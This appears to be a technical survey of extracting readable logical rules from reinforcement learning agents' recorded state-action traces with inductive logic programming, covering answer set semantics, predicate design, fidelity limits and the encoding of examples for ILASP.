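# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with inductive logic programming: extracting logical rules from state-action traces

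## Policies, traces and logical rules: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training produces a policy, a mapping from states to actions, usually stored as a neural network or a large table that is hard for people to understand. Inductive logic programming (ILP), another branch of machine learning, searches for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, account for a set of examples. To explain a policy, researchers can record which actions a trained agent takes in which states, treat these records as examples, and use ILP to search for a short set of rules that reproduces the agent's choices.

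In one example, an agent on a grid with two rocks earns a reward the first time it samples each rock. One run might look like the table below, where dist(1,2) means rock 1 is two cells away and sampled(1) means the agent has sampled rock 1.

| Step | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dist(1,2), dist(2,4) | east |
| 2 | dist(1,1), dist(2,3) | east |
| 3 | dist(1,0), dist(2,2) | sample(1) |
| 4 | dist(1,0), dist(2,2), sampled(1) | north |
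| 5 | dist(1,1), dist(2,1), sampled(1) | north |
| 6 | dist(1,2), dist(2,0), sampled(1) | sample(2) |

A single rule sums up when this agent samples:

```
sample(R) :- dist(R,0), not sampled(R).
```

Under this rule, the agent samples a rock if it is standing on the rock and has not sampled it yet. The rule yields sample(1) at step 3, sample(2) at step 6 and nothing at the other steps. Moves need separate rules. The run is invented, but the task is a simplified version of rocksample, a planning benchmark. *From POMDP executions to policy specifications* (Meli, Mazzi and colleagues, 2022) reports a rule much like this one, learned from roughly the better half of 1,000 runs of a planner. That rule also required that the rock be the current target and that the planner put the chance of it being valuable at 90% or more.

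### The agent and its policy

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s,a), a transition function T(s,a,s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

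$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and training looks for a policy whose expected return is high. If each rock pays 10 and γ is 0.9, the run in the table has a return of 0.9² × 10 + 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 14.0, because the two samples come two and five steps after the start.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At step 3, sampling has a value of 10 + 0.9³ × 10, about 17.3. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest value in every state, so it always takes the same action in the same state unless actions tie. A stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and draws one. Stochastic policies are hard to capture in rules because the agent can go east on one visit to a state and north on the next, and a rule that derives only one of these actions will contradict some of the recorded actions.

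A trace is the sequence of state-action pairs from one run. It records the chosen actions but not the values behind them, so an action rated slightly above the alternatives looks the same as one rated far above them. If the policy depends only on the current state, each pair can serve as a separate example, regardless of order. This doesn't hold for an agent with memory, whose choice may depend on earlier steps that the pair leaves out.

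Real states are much harder to work with than the ones in the table. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a road-crossing task as its running example. Each state holds six numbers (position, velocity, heading) for each of up to fifteen vehicles, or up to 90 in total. A neural network turns them into one of three actions: slow down, hold speed or speed up. Somebody has to write a function by hand, called the feature map, to turn such numbers into atoms like dist(1,2), and the rules can use only what that function provides.

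Some agents do not see the full state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations, and a planner works from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. The trace then pairs actions with beliefs or observations instead of states.

### Atoms, rules and answer sets

An atom is a predicate applied to arguments, such as dist(R,D), where R and D are variables. An atom without variables, such as dist(1,0), is called ground. Grounding a rule means replacing its variables with values in every possible way. On the 12-by-12 grid with four rocks that Meli and colleagues used, distances run from 0 to 22, so dist(R,D) alone has 92 ground instances. A rule with variables can cover all these instances in one line, whereas a table of if-then cases would need an entry for each.

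The part of a rule to the left of the :- sign is the head, and the part to the right is the body. The head follows when every condition in the body holds. Conditions can include comparisons such as D <= 2. Several rules can share a head, and any one of them is enough to derive it.

In a rule body, "not" means negation as failure, so not sampled(2) holds when nothing in the program supports sampled(2), and the program doesn't need to list the rocks the agent hasn't sampled. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that ILP usually makes the same closed-world assumption about its data, counting whatever is not explicitly true as false. This assumption needs some care when the agent can see only part of its environment. The warehouse robots that Veronese and colleagues also studied see only three cells in each direction, so a missing shelf atom may mean that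 there is no shelf or that one is just out of view.

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), gave rules with "not" an exact meaning. Most authors now call their stable models answer sets, and answer set programming (ASP) means writing programs to be read in this way. The definition is a test that one applies to a candidate set M of ground atoms:

1. Ground the program.
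2. Delete every rule whose body contains "not b" for some atom b in M.
3. Strip the remaining "not" conditions from the rules that are left.
4. Work out the smallest set of atoms that satisfies what remains. If it equals M, then M is an answer set.

Step 3 of the run shows the test at work. The facts are dist(1,0) and dist(2,2), and the sampling rule has two ground instances:

```
sample(1) :- dist(1,0), not sampled(1).
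sample(2) :- dist(2,0), not sampled(2).
```

Let M be {dist(1,0), dist(2,2), sample(1)}. Neither sampled(1) nor sampled(2) is in M, so we keep both rule instances and remove their negated conditions, which leaves "sample(1) if dist(1,0)" and "sample(2) if dist(2,0)". The facts satisfy the body of the first rule but not the second. The smallest set that contains the facts and satisfies both rules is therefore the two facts plus sample(1). This is M, so M passes. The set containing only the two facts fails because it leaves the same rules, which still produce sample(1), and the set does not contain sample(1).

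At step 4 there is one more fact, sampled(1). The test now deletes the first instance, so the answer set contains only the three facts. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic but is what rules of the form "do this, unless" need.

Some programs have no answer set, and some have several. Gelfond and Lifschitz give "p if not p" as an example of the first, and the pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" as an example of the second. Rules that lead from features to actions have exactly one answer set for each state, provided that actions appear only in heads and the features are supplied as facts. But that set can contain no action, as at step 4, or two. Since a policy always produces an action, anyone who wants to compare the rules with it, or to run them, has to decide how to handle these cases.

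### What counts as a solution

An ILP task has three parts: background knowledge, a hypothesis space and examples. In Cropper and Dumančić's first illustration, the background knowledge lists people's jobs and whether they enjoy lego, and the examples are one happy person and three who are not. The learned rule, which separates the happy person from the others, is that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy. The hypothesis space is the set of programs that the learner may consider. It is infinite without restrictions, so the user limits it, for example by declaring which predicates may appear in heads and bodies and how many variables a rule may have.

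Most of the work on agents uses ILASP, a system that learns answer set programs. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes it. An ILASP example can have its own context, a set of facts that apply only to that example, along with atoms that must appear (the inclusions) and atoms that must not (the exclusions). For a recorded step, the context is the state's atoms, the inclusion is the action the agent took, and the exclusions are the actions it did not take. Given background knowledge B, a rule set H and a context C, H covers the example if at least one answer set of B ∪ H ∪ C contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions. In the strict version of the task, a solution must cover every example, and ILASP looks for the shortest solution. With noisy data, it can leave some examples uncovered but incurs a penalty for doing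 so.

By the strict standard the sampling rule is not a solution for the six-step run, because it derives none of the four moves. If the hypothesis space allows rock numbers in bodies, two more rules finish the job:

```
east  :- dist(1,D), D >= 1, not sampled(1).
north :- dist(2,D), D >= 1, sampled(1).
```

The three rules cover all six steps, but the new ones make no sense as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. They send it east until it has dealt with rock 1 and north after that, wherever the rocks are. They fit only because rock 1 happened to lie to the east and rock 2 to the north of it. The predicates give distances but not directions, so they cannot express a sensible rule for moving, and a single run contains no counterexample to the bad rules. An ILP solution only has to fit the given examples using the given predicates. Meli and colleagues, by contrast, included each rock's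 horizontal and vertical offset among their predicates and varied the positions of the rocks and the agent from run to run.

### Extracting logic or training it

A logical policy can also be trained directly. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes post-hoc explanation, where a second model explains a black box after training, from intrinsic interpretability, where the policy itself belongs to a class that people can read.

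The intrinsic route mostly goes through differentiable ILP, which replaces the discrete search for rules by gradient descent on weights. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained first-order policies this way on cliff-walking and block-stacking tasks; *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023) credits them with being the first to bring differentiable ILP into reinforcement learning. The variant in Bueff and Belle (2023), in *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning*, shows the mechanism well. Every candidate condition has a truth value x and a membership weight m, both between 0 and 1, and a soft "and" multiplies together the terms

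$$1 - m(1 - x).$$

When m = 0, the term equals 1 whatever x is, so the condition has no effect. When m = 1, the term equals x, so the rule applies only if the condition is true. Training adjusts the weights according to reward, and the conditions whose weights end above a threshold make up the readable rule. Bueff and Belle applied this to two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft.

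With a policy of this kind, whether the rules match the agent is a much smaller worry, because the rules are the agent, apart from the effect of the threshold. However, somebody has to choose the logical architecture before training starts, and Ma and colleagues point to high memory and computing demands in the differentiable methods that preceded theirs. Extraction works on any agent that can be recorded and leaves it unchanged, but it produces a second object, and how closely that object resembles the agent is an open question every time. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) is a clear example: the teacher is a frozen neural policy, trained without regard to readability, and the product is an ordered list of clauses that runs in an ordinary Prolog system. Of the two approaches, only extraction can be used on an agent that already exists and has to stay as it is.

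### Where the idea comes from

Logical policies are older than deep reinforcement learning. Relational reinforcement learning, introduced in 1998 and described in a full journal article in 2001, combined trial-and-error learning of action values with a learner of logical decision trees. In the blocks world, a toy domain of stacking and unstacking, the program collected state-action pairs with their estimated values and fitted a logical tree to them. It could then fit a second tree that classified actions as optimal or not. This second tree is a logical policy learned from state-action examples, so most of the technique already existed. The aim was to improve learning and transfer to new goals and larger problems, not to explain a finished agent.

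The current line of work started with planners. The 2022 rocksample study by Meli and colleagues had 8,487 examples for each action, and its rules covered more than 73% of them. *Learning logic specifications for soft policy guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) fed such rules back into the planner to bias its search. The longer journal version, *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli), appeared in February 2024. A planner of this kind computes each action anew by simulation, so it has no stored policy to inspect. However, its traces have the same form as a reinforcement learning agent's, and the method carries over with little change.

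The answer-set method reached trained agents in November 2023, when Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) extracted three rules from a simulated car that had learned to put pedestrians' safety first, in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*. In January 2025, *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) moved the rule learning inside training and used the rules to steer exploration, so the method no longer left the agent unchanged. The July 2026 paper by Veronese and colleagues went back to observing agents and extended the method to several agents acting at once. Daniele Meli and Alessandro Farinelli of the University of Verona co-wrote all six of these answer-set papers, so the method is consistent, but the evidence comes very largely from one laboratory.

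### Four questions for a finished rule set

Reading the rules is a poor way to tell whether they match the agent. Veronese and colleagues describe the rules from their warehouse robots as "human-readable and, apparently, meaningful", and they do read sensibly. Yet the team's score for how often the rules derive the action the agent took peaked at almost 30%.

How well a rule set performs when run is a separate question from how closely it matches the agent. A rule set that differs from the agent in many states may collect less return than the agent, or more. A driving rule set that agrees with the agent in 99 states out of 100 can still be useless if the remaining state is the one where the car has to brake.

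Traces alone cannot establish an agent's reasons, although the 2023 driving paper by Veronese and colleagues presents its rules as "the rationale behind the optimal policy". ILASP received only a list of states, described in predicates that people had chosen, and a list of actions, with nothing from inside the agent. If pedestrians only ever appear near a crossing, "slow down near pedestrians" and "slow down near crossings" fit the traces equally well. ILASP selects the shorter rule, but the agent may be responding to either pedestrians or crossings. To find out which, someone has to place a pedestrian where there is no crossing and observe what the agent does.

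By ILP's demanding standard, learned rules help a reader if people given the rules do measurably better at the task than they did without them. Cropper and Dumančić trace this standard to Donald Michie's 1988 notion of "ultra-strong" machine learning. In 2026, Veronese and colleagues chose instead to design metrics that involve no readers, arguing that user studies are subjective and vary from one audience to the next.

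## Choosing the predicates that describe states and actions

In the two-rock example, the learner produced absurd rules for moving because its predicates described distances but not directions. Such an omission is harder to spot in a realistic task.

### From raw numbers to atoms

Besides the feature map, Veronese and colleagues use an action map, which turns each action into one ground atom. In their road-crossing task, called Intersection, a vehicle's x and y positions range from −100 to 100 and its velocities from −20 to 20, and its heading comes as a sine and a cosine. The feature map has six predicates to work with:

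- obs_is_close(Id,Dist) and obs_is_far(Id,Dist): vehicle Id is nearer, or farther, than Dist
- same_lane(Id): vehicle Id is in the agent's lane
- obs_front(Id): vehicle Id is directly ahead
- obs_is_crossing(Id) and ego_is_crossing: vehicle Id, or the agent itself, is crossing the intersection

Id runs from 0 to 14 and Dist from 0 to 100. In an invented example, the junction is at the origin and the agent is at (2, 30), driving towards the junction. For every other vehicle, the map computes its distance to the agent, compares it with the values of Dist, and then checks the lane and the junction.

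| Vehicle | Position | Velocity | Distance | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (2, 11.7) | (0, −5) | 18.3 | same_lane(3), obs_front(3), obs_is_far(3,18), obs_is_close(3,19) |
| 7 | (−4, −2) | (9, 0) | 32.6 | obs_is_crossing(7), obs_is_far(7,32), obs_is_close(7,33) |

The table shows only the tightest distance atoms. Taken literally, the definitions also make obs_is_close(3,20), obs_is_close(3,21) and so on true, up to 100. A rule can now refer to any crossing vehicle within 35 units:

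```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(Id), obs_is_close(Id,D), D <= 35.
```

The action map is simpler here because the three actions become the atoms slower, idle and faster. If the agent output a steering angle instead, someone would first have to divide the angle into ranges.

The velocity column doesn't affect the atoms, so vehicle 3's row would produce the same ones if the vehicle were standing still. Veronese and colleagues note that their predicates need only positions, so the learner never receives speeds or headings. Their rules captured the idle action less well than slower or faster. The researchers attribute this to the variety of situations in which the agent holds its speed, since holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one. But no predicate describes the agent's speed, so the rules could not distinguish the two.

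Rounding and capping values also lose information. Vehicles at 18.3 and 18.9 get the same atoms, and so do vehicles at 110 and 150, because Dist stops at 100. In Simple Adversary, another of the team's tasks, two agents guard a landmark against a third, and the coordinates are small decimals. The map multiplies them by ten and truncates them, so a difference of less than 0.1 can disappear. Finer steps and wider ranges keep more information, but every extra constant adds a condition for the learner to try.

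If the agent sees only part of its environment, the map should be defined over what the agent receives. The warehouse robots see three cells in each direction, so their distance atoms run only from 0 to 3. A map that read the simulator's full state could produce rules about a shelf the robot could not see. If the agent has memory, its current observation may not be enough to explain its action, because it may be heading for a shelf it saw five steps ago. The atoms must then also describe earlier observations or the agent's belief, as they did for the rocksample planner.

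### When different situations get the same atoms

Suppose 100 recorded steps have the same atoms, but the agent braked in 60 of them and kept its speed in 40. A deterministic rule set always derives the same result from the same atoms, so it can match the agent in at most 60 of these steps, even with a better learner or a longer search. Rules that derived both actions would cover none of the 100, because each ILASP example excludes the actions not taken. Choosing randomly between the actions in the agent's own proportions would match only 52 steps on average.

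Over a whole set of N recorded steps, the best attainable match is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\max_{a}\, n(c,a),$$

where n(c,a) counts the steps with atom set c and action a. Anyone can compute it before learning starts. Run the feature map over every recorded state, put each state's atoms in a fixed order so that equal sets become equal strings, and count the actions under each string. With 1,000 steps in three groups, the result might be:

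| Atom set | slower | idle | faster | Best possible matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 190 | 5 | 190 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 610 | 610 |

The limit is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. If the finished rules match 84%, more searching will gain little, and the effort is better spent on the predicates. ILASP also returns the number of examples it could not cover, which *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) calls crucial for data from stochastic processes. But that number is available only after the search, and it counts collisions together with steps for which the learner failed to find a rule, so it must be compared with the limit to separate the two causes.

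Giving the agent one raw state from a mixed group several times shows why the group is mixed. If its action changes, the policy is stochastic or depends on memory, and no predicate about the current state will help. If the action stays the same, something in the raw numbers distinguishes the 60 steps from the 40, and comparing speeds or headings may reveal it.

An absence of collisions is much weaker evidence about the predicates. With fourteen other vehicles and 101 possible distances, almost every recorded step may have a unique set of atoms, and the limit is then close to 100% however poor the predicates are. It is worth reporting how many groups contain a single step, and repeating the count with distances rounded to the nearest ten, because rounded distances are closer to what a short rule can use.

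### One task in two vocabularies

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán compared vocabularies while holding the learning method fixed. The task was MiniGrid's DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the far room. Garrido-Merchán trained a neural agent on an 8-by-8 grid with fifteen random seeds and, using only that grid, extracted five student policies from each trained agent. One student was an ordered list of Prolog clauses. The other four were decision trees, two built with standard CART and two with a version of VIPER, which gives more weight to states where the agent strongly prefers one action.

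One tree of each kind used the same relational features as the clauses, such as facing_key and carrying_key, and the other used the absolute row and column of the agent and the objects. All the students then ran on grids of three sizes without further training. The returns below are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 | Median size | Fidelity on 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
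| Original agent | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | – | – |
| Prolog clauses, relational | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses | 0.907 |
| CART, relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves | about 0.987 |
| VIPER, relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves | about 0.987 |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves | – |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves | – |

The relational trees transferred as well as the clauses did, so the vocabulary, rather than the logical form, made the difference. A test like "agent column at least 5" refers to a different place once the grid changes size, while "facing the key" means the same on any grid. The coordinate trees did poorly even on the training size. The paper's introduction says that they match there, but their scores of 0.612 and 0.505 are far below the original agent's 0.966.

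The short clause list owes a lot to one predicate. Its first clause is essentially

```
act(S,A) :- nav(S,goal,A).
```

which reads as "head for the goal if there is a path to it". Behind nav is a breadth-first search through the open cells, which respects walls and the locked door and returns the turn or forward step that starts a shortest path. Agents in this task spend most of their time walking, and the clauses tell the reader nothing about how they choose a route. In a similar two-room task in the same paper, the decision list has eight clauses, while the full program, including the path search, has 133 lines.

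Garrido-Merchán also supplied the path search himself, and the network may find its way by different means that happen to produce short routes. The clauses' lower fidelity is consistent with this, because when two routes are equally short, nav may pick one and the agent the other. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the transfer comes from relational features in general, because all three successful students had the path search available and no student had the other relational features without it.

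### Thresholds on continuous features

Some tasks have no objects for predicates to relate. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the state consists of four numbers, and the obvious predicates are thresholds on each number. Garrido-Merchán divides each feature into B bins that hold equal shares of the visited values, which divides a space of d features into B^d cells. All states in a cell have the same atoms, so rules built from these thresholds must choose the same action throughout the cell. The best rule set therefore takes the agent's most frequent action in each cell.

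The paper proves that the lowest attainable disagreement with the agent shrinks at least as fast as 1/B if the states and the boundary between actions are reasonably well behaved. If the boundary is oblique, meaning that it is flat but depends on two or more features, the disagreement shrinks no faster than 1/B, and the number of cells along the boundary grows as B^(d−1).

Take an agent that brakes whenever its speed exceeds its distance to the car ahead, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the states spread evenly over the square. Ten bins per feature give 100 cells. The line where speed equals distance cuts ten of them in half, and the rules can be right everywhere in the other 90. Each cell holds 1% of the states and half of each cut cell goes wrong, so the disagreement is 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. With 20 bins, the line cuts 20 cells that hold 0.25% each, and the disagreement falls to 2.5%.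 Ten rules are enough for the ten-bin version, one for each step of a staircase along the line:

```
brake :- distance < 0.1.
brake :- speed >= 0.1, distance < 0.2.
brake :- speed >= 0.2, distance < 0.3.
```

and so on up to speed >= 0.9. The 20-bin version needs twenty.

The number of boundary cells needed to reduce the disagreement rises steeply with the number of features. Halving the disagreement multiplies the number of cells by 2 with two features, by 8 with four, and by 128 with eight. Garrido-Merchán checked both rates numerically on an oblique boundary in two, three and four dimensions. On logarithmic scales, the disagreement had slopes of −0.995, −1.060 and −1.045, against a predicted −1, and the cell count had slopes of 1.000, 2.011 and 2.909, against a predicted 1, 2 and 3.

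Rule sets learned from trained agents grew more slowly. Between two and twelve bins per feature, the number of clauses rose from 9 to about 120 on CartPole, from about 12 to about 85 on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm, six features), and from 20 to about 300 on the eight-feature LunarLander. The CartPole increase is 13-fold, whereas B^(d−1) would give 216-fold. The paper does not present these counts as a test of the formula, which describes the cells that a worst-case boundary crosses. One clause can cover many cells, and a greedy learner may produce a list far from the best possible one. Even so, fidelity on CartPole and Acrobot passed 0.95 by eight bins.

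In the braking example, the difficulty comes entirely from the choice of predicates. With a predicate for "speed exceeds distance", one rule would reproduce the agent exactly. An engineer might well think of this predicate, because drivers compare speed with distance. For a two-link arm with six features, it is much less clear which combination of features to define as a predicate.

### Who picks the predicates, and what they leave out

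People picked the predicates in the studies of agents described so far, and the same is true of robot demonstrations. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) taught a system to build block towers and supplied by hand the predicates, the concepts to learn and the mapping from states to atoms. They call this lack of autonomy their primary limitation. Their ILP system, Popper, also cannot work directly with raw continuous features. They saved some manual work by having the system learn in stages. It first learned which material belongs at which height, and they added that rule to the background knowledge so that the definition of a tower could use it.

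The same predicate name can need different definitions in different environments. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder also requires standing on the same platform. In Seaquest, height is irrelevant, and in Skiing the relevant position is the midpoint between two flags. Programmers usually write a separate definition for each game. GRAIL instead starts with a general definition from a language model and adjusts it while the agent learns to play. The adjustment has to be limited, because a definition trained on reward alone can lose any meaning that a person would recognise as "left of". Readers of a rule should therefore see the definitions of its predicates as well as their names.

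An omitted predicate does the most harm when an included one correlates with it. Otherwise, collisions reveal the omission. Shindo and colleagues mention that agents trained on Pong often attend to the opponent's position instead of the ball. Someone writing predicates for Pong would certainly include the ball but could easily forget the opponent's paddle. Since that paddle tends to follow the ball, rules about the ball would match such an agent's actions most of the time. The collision count might be low, but the explanation would still be wrong.

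Veronese and colleagues also test for the opposite error, including predicates that add nothing. They scramble the constants of one predicate at a time, for instance changing "carrying a good shelf" to "carrying a bad shelf", and measure how much less often the rules derive the agent's action. In the warehouse, scrambling the robot's own status or the positions of good shelves caused the largest drops, and they conclude that they could probably remove the predicate for other robots. The test shows what the rules depend on, which may differ from what the agent depends on, and it cannot detect a missing predicate.

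Selection from a large stock of candidates can be automatic. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, call a yes-or-no feature decision-relevant if removing it would merge states that need different actions. Their method also weighs how much a merger matters. For two states s and s′, it computes the largest gap in action value,

$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|,$$

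and then looks for the k features that leave the smallest total gap among merged pairs, while aiming to keep apart most pairs with different actions. If ε is the largest gap between any two merged states, a policy built on the chosen features loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in value compared with the best policy. At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000ε. In a task that pays between 0 and 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty unless ε is below 0.005.

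The selection worked better than the guarantee suggests. With a quarter of the candidates allowed (three out of twelve on CartPole) and error-free features, it beat random choice and two simple alternatives in four of five tasks. The margins ranged from 5% on the Atari game Boxing to 159% on CartPole, but it did poorly on Pong. These figures measure the returns of new policies trained on the selected features, not agreement with an existing agent. Applying the method to extraction would also require the agent's action values, which a trace does not contain.

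### Inventing predicates and asking language models for them

Some ILP systems can create new predicates, which is called predicate invention. These predicates tend to have names like inv_1 and to be hard to read. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using a language model to name them, although each name is only a guess at what the definition means.

Other work gives language models a larger role. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) uses them to design the predicates and rule restrictions that experts normally write. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) asks a vision-language model whether a predicate holds in an image and treats the answer "unknown" as false. Borys and Stepanova object that such models can be unreliable on logically complex predicates, and prefer to use rules to build these from simple ones. In *ALBI* (2026), a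 language model proposes the rules and a Prolog system tests them, but the user still declares the permitted predicates in advance.

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on predicate invention. The experiment disguised nine types of poker hand as trains, with cards as cars and suits as shapes, so that language models could not rely on knowing poker. The starting vocabulary had three predicates. Aleph, an ordinary ILP system, learned none of the nine concepts when it had to treat the cards as an unordered set. For example, a pair requires two different cards of equal rank, and Aleph could not introduce the condition that the cards differ. A language model included this condition in a new predicate, has_duplicate_rank, and the rule for a pair then needed only that predicate.

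Across seven language models, predicates invented in a single round led to the correct rule in 58% of trials. The rate rose to 73% when the models criticised their own proposals, and to 80% when Prolog ran each proposed predicate on examples and returned the results so the models could revise it.

ADVENT also includes a quick test of whether the existing predicates are adequate. It takes a small sample of examples and searches for a general rule starting from each of a few positive ones. If every resulting rule covers only the example it started from, the predicates are too weak. For agents, this test would complement the collision count, because it can detect predicates that distinguish all the recorded steps but allow no rule to cover two of them.

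Yu and colleagues tested their method only on the disguised poker hands, where every concept has a correct definition and a trial succeeds when the system finds it. An agent's policy may have no such definition. Language models are also likely to suggest concepts that people find natural, such as the ball in Pong, and so to miss the same ones a human author would. It would be safer to have them propose many candidates, including unlikely ones, and use the agent's recorded choices to decide which to keep.

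## Recording the agent and turning its steps into examples

The feature map limits what a rule can refer to. The recording determines which states the learner receives and which action it has to reproduce in each. Rules learned from a poor recording can agree with the agent in most of the recorded states and still fail when someone runs them as a policy.

### Which runs and actions to record

When the agent's policy is stochastic, a recording can keep either the action the agent sampled or the most probable one. Keeping the most probable action makes learning easier because each state always gets the same label. But the examples then describe a greedy version of the agent, which may behave quite differently from the original.

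*From Black Box to Executable Logic* shows how large the difference between sampling actions and choosing them greedily can be in a two-room key-and-door task. Garrido-Merchán stopped the training of fifteen agents early. Their average return was about 0.71 when they sampled their actions and about 0.24 when they acted greedily, against a best possible return of 0.81. A likely reason is that moves have fixed outcomes, so a greedy agent that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop until time runs out, while a sampling agent would eventually break out of it. For fully trained agents, the averages were much closer, at roughly 0.77 and 0.74. The clauses in this study imitate the greedy version, so they explain a different policy from the deployed one if the deployed agent samples its actions.

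The choice of checkpoint raises a similar problem, because training produces a long series of policies. In 2026, Veronese and colleagues relearned the rules at successive checkpoints and found that the rules kept changing after the return had levelled off. They conclude that the policies were still changing too. Some of the change may come from the rule learner, since two samples of runs from the same checkpoint can produce different rules. Relearning from a second sample would show how much. All traces should come from one frozen checkpoint, the one that people will use.

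Starting states should vary, or the rules will reflect accidental features of the layout, as in the two-rock example. For their 2023 driving study, Veronese and colleagues recorded about 36,000 runs with random starting positions and pedestrian movements, and generated 4,000 examples from them. The agent averaged 5.3 steps per run, so this is about 2% of the recorded steps. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the examples.

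Some researchers also select runs by their return. Meli and colleagues, for instance, learned their rocksample rules from roughly the better half of the planner's runs. This makes sense if the aim is to obtain good rules, but auditing an agent requires the bad runs as well, because rules learned without them describe a better agent than the one being audited.

Neighbouring steps within a run are often nearly identical, so 10,000 steps may contain only a few hundred different situations. Keeping one copy of each combination of atoms and action, with a count, saves time. Test steps should come from separate runs, because otherwise most of them will be near-copies of the training examples.

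Rare actions need more care. Suppose a car brakes in 100 of 10,000 recorded steps. A random sample of 500 steps will contain about five of these, and a rule set that never predicts braking will match about 99% of the sample. Keeping all 100 braking steps and drawing 400 of the others gives the learner more braking examples, but it distorts the overall score. If the rules match 60% of the braking steps and 95% of the others, they match 88% of the sample but almost 95% of the full recording. Reporting a separate score for each action avoids this distortion.

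Resampling can't help much if the agent hardly ever takes the action. In Simple Adversary, the landmarks were often nearly level, and after a certain point in training the adversary rarely moved up or down. The rules for these two moves then stopped matching its behavior altogether. To find out when such an agent would go up, someone would have to start runs with one landmark well above the other.

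A small task may need no sampling. The two-room task has 16,944 reachable states. A program can list them by starting from every possible initial state and adding the states that any action leads to, until no new ones appear. Garrido-Merchán queried the agent in all of them and weighted each state by how often the agent visits it.

### From one step to one example

In the junction scene from the previous section, vehicle 3 is ahead of the agent in its lane and vehicle 7 is crossing. Suppose the agent slows down. In ILASP's notation, the step becomes:

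```
#pos(step1@10, {slower}, {idle, faster}, {
  same_lane(3). obs_front(3).
  obs_is_far(3,18). obs_is_close(3,19).
  obs_is_crossing(7).
  obs_is_far(7,32). obs_is_close(7,33).
}).
```

The example is named step1, and 10 is the penalty for leaving it uncovered. If an example has no penalty, the rules must cover it, according to ILASP's *Noisy Examples*. The three pairs of braces hold the included action, the excluded actions and the context. Only the tightest distance atoms appear here; the full context has 101 distance atoms for vehicle 3 alone.

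The rule from the previous section, which slows the car when a crossing vehicle is within 35 units, derives slower from this context. It derives neither of the other actions, so it covers the example. If the rule set also contained

```
idle :- same_lane(Id).
```

the answer set would include idle, which the example excludes, and the example would no longer count as covered.

This is the encoding that Veronese and colleagues used in 2026, with one example per step and every other action excluded. Their 2023 encoding made two examples out of each step. In the step they use as an illustration, the car moves fast downwards, with an obstacle one cell to the left, the goal two cells down and a pedestrian three cells down. Written out in full, it gives:

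```
#pos({move_fast(down)}, {}, {
  ped_pos(down,3). goal_pos(down,2). obs_pos(left,1).
}).
#pos({}, {move_slow(right), move_slow(left),
          move_slow(forward), move_slow(down)}, {
  ped_pos(down,3). goal_pos(down,2). obs_pos(left,1).
}).
```

Neither example excludes moving fast in another direction. Suppose the goal were also three cells to the right, so that the context contained goal_pos(right,3) as well, and the learner proposed this rule:

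```
move_fast(V) :- goal_pos(V,D), D > 1.
```

The rule derives both move_fast(down) and move_fast(right), but it still covers both examples. ILASP is biased toward short rules, so it leaves out the condition that would decide between the two directions. The 2026 encoding would exclude all seven other actions, so the rule would fail. Adding the three missing move_fast atoms to the second example would fix the older encoding just as well.

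The pairs also affect what coverage means. By the definition in ILASP's *Partial Interpretations*, rules cover an example with no inclusions as long as they derive none of its excluded actions. An empty rule set derives no actions, so it covers all such examples, which make up 50% of the total if every step produces a complete pair. The 2023 rules covered about 70% of the examples. On the same assumption, they covered both examples in somewhere between 40% and 70% of the steps. The share is 40% if they covered one example from each remaining step, and 70% if they covered neither. In the 2026 encoding an empty rule set covers nothing, so its coverage figures are not comparable with those from 2023.

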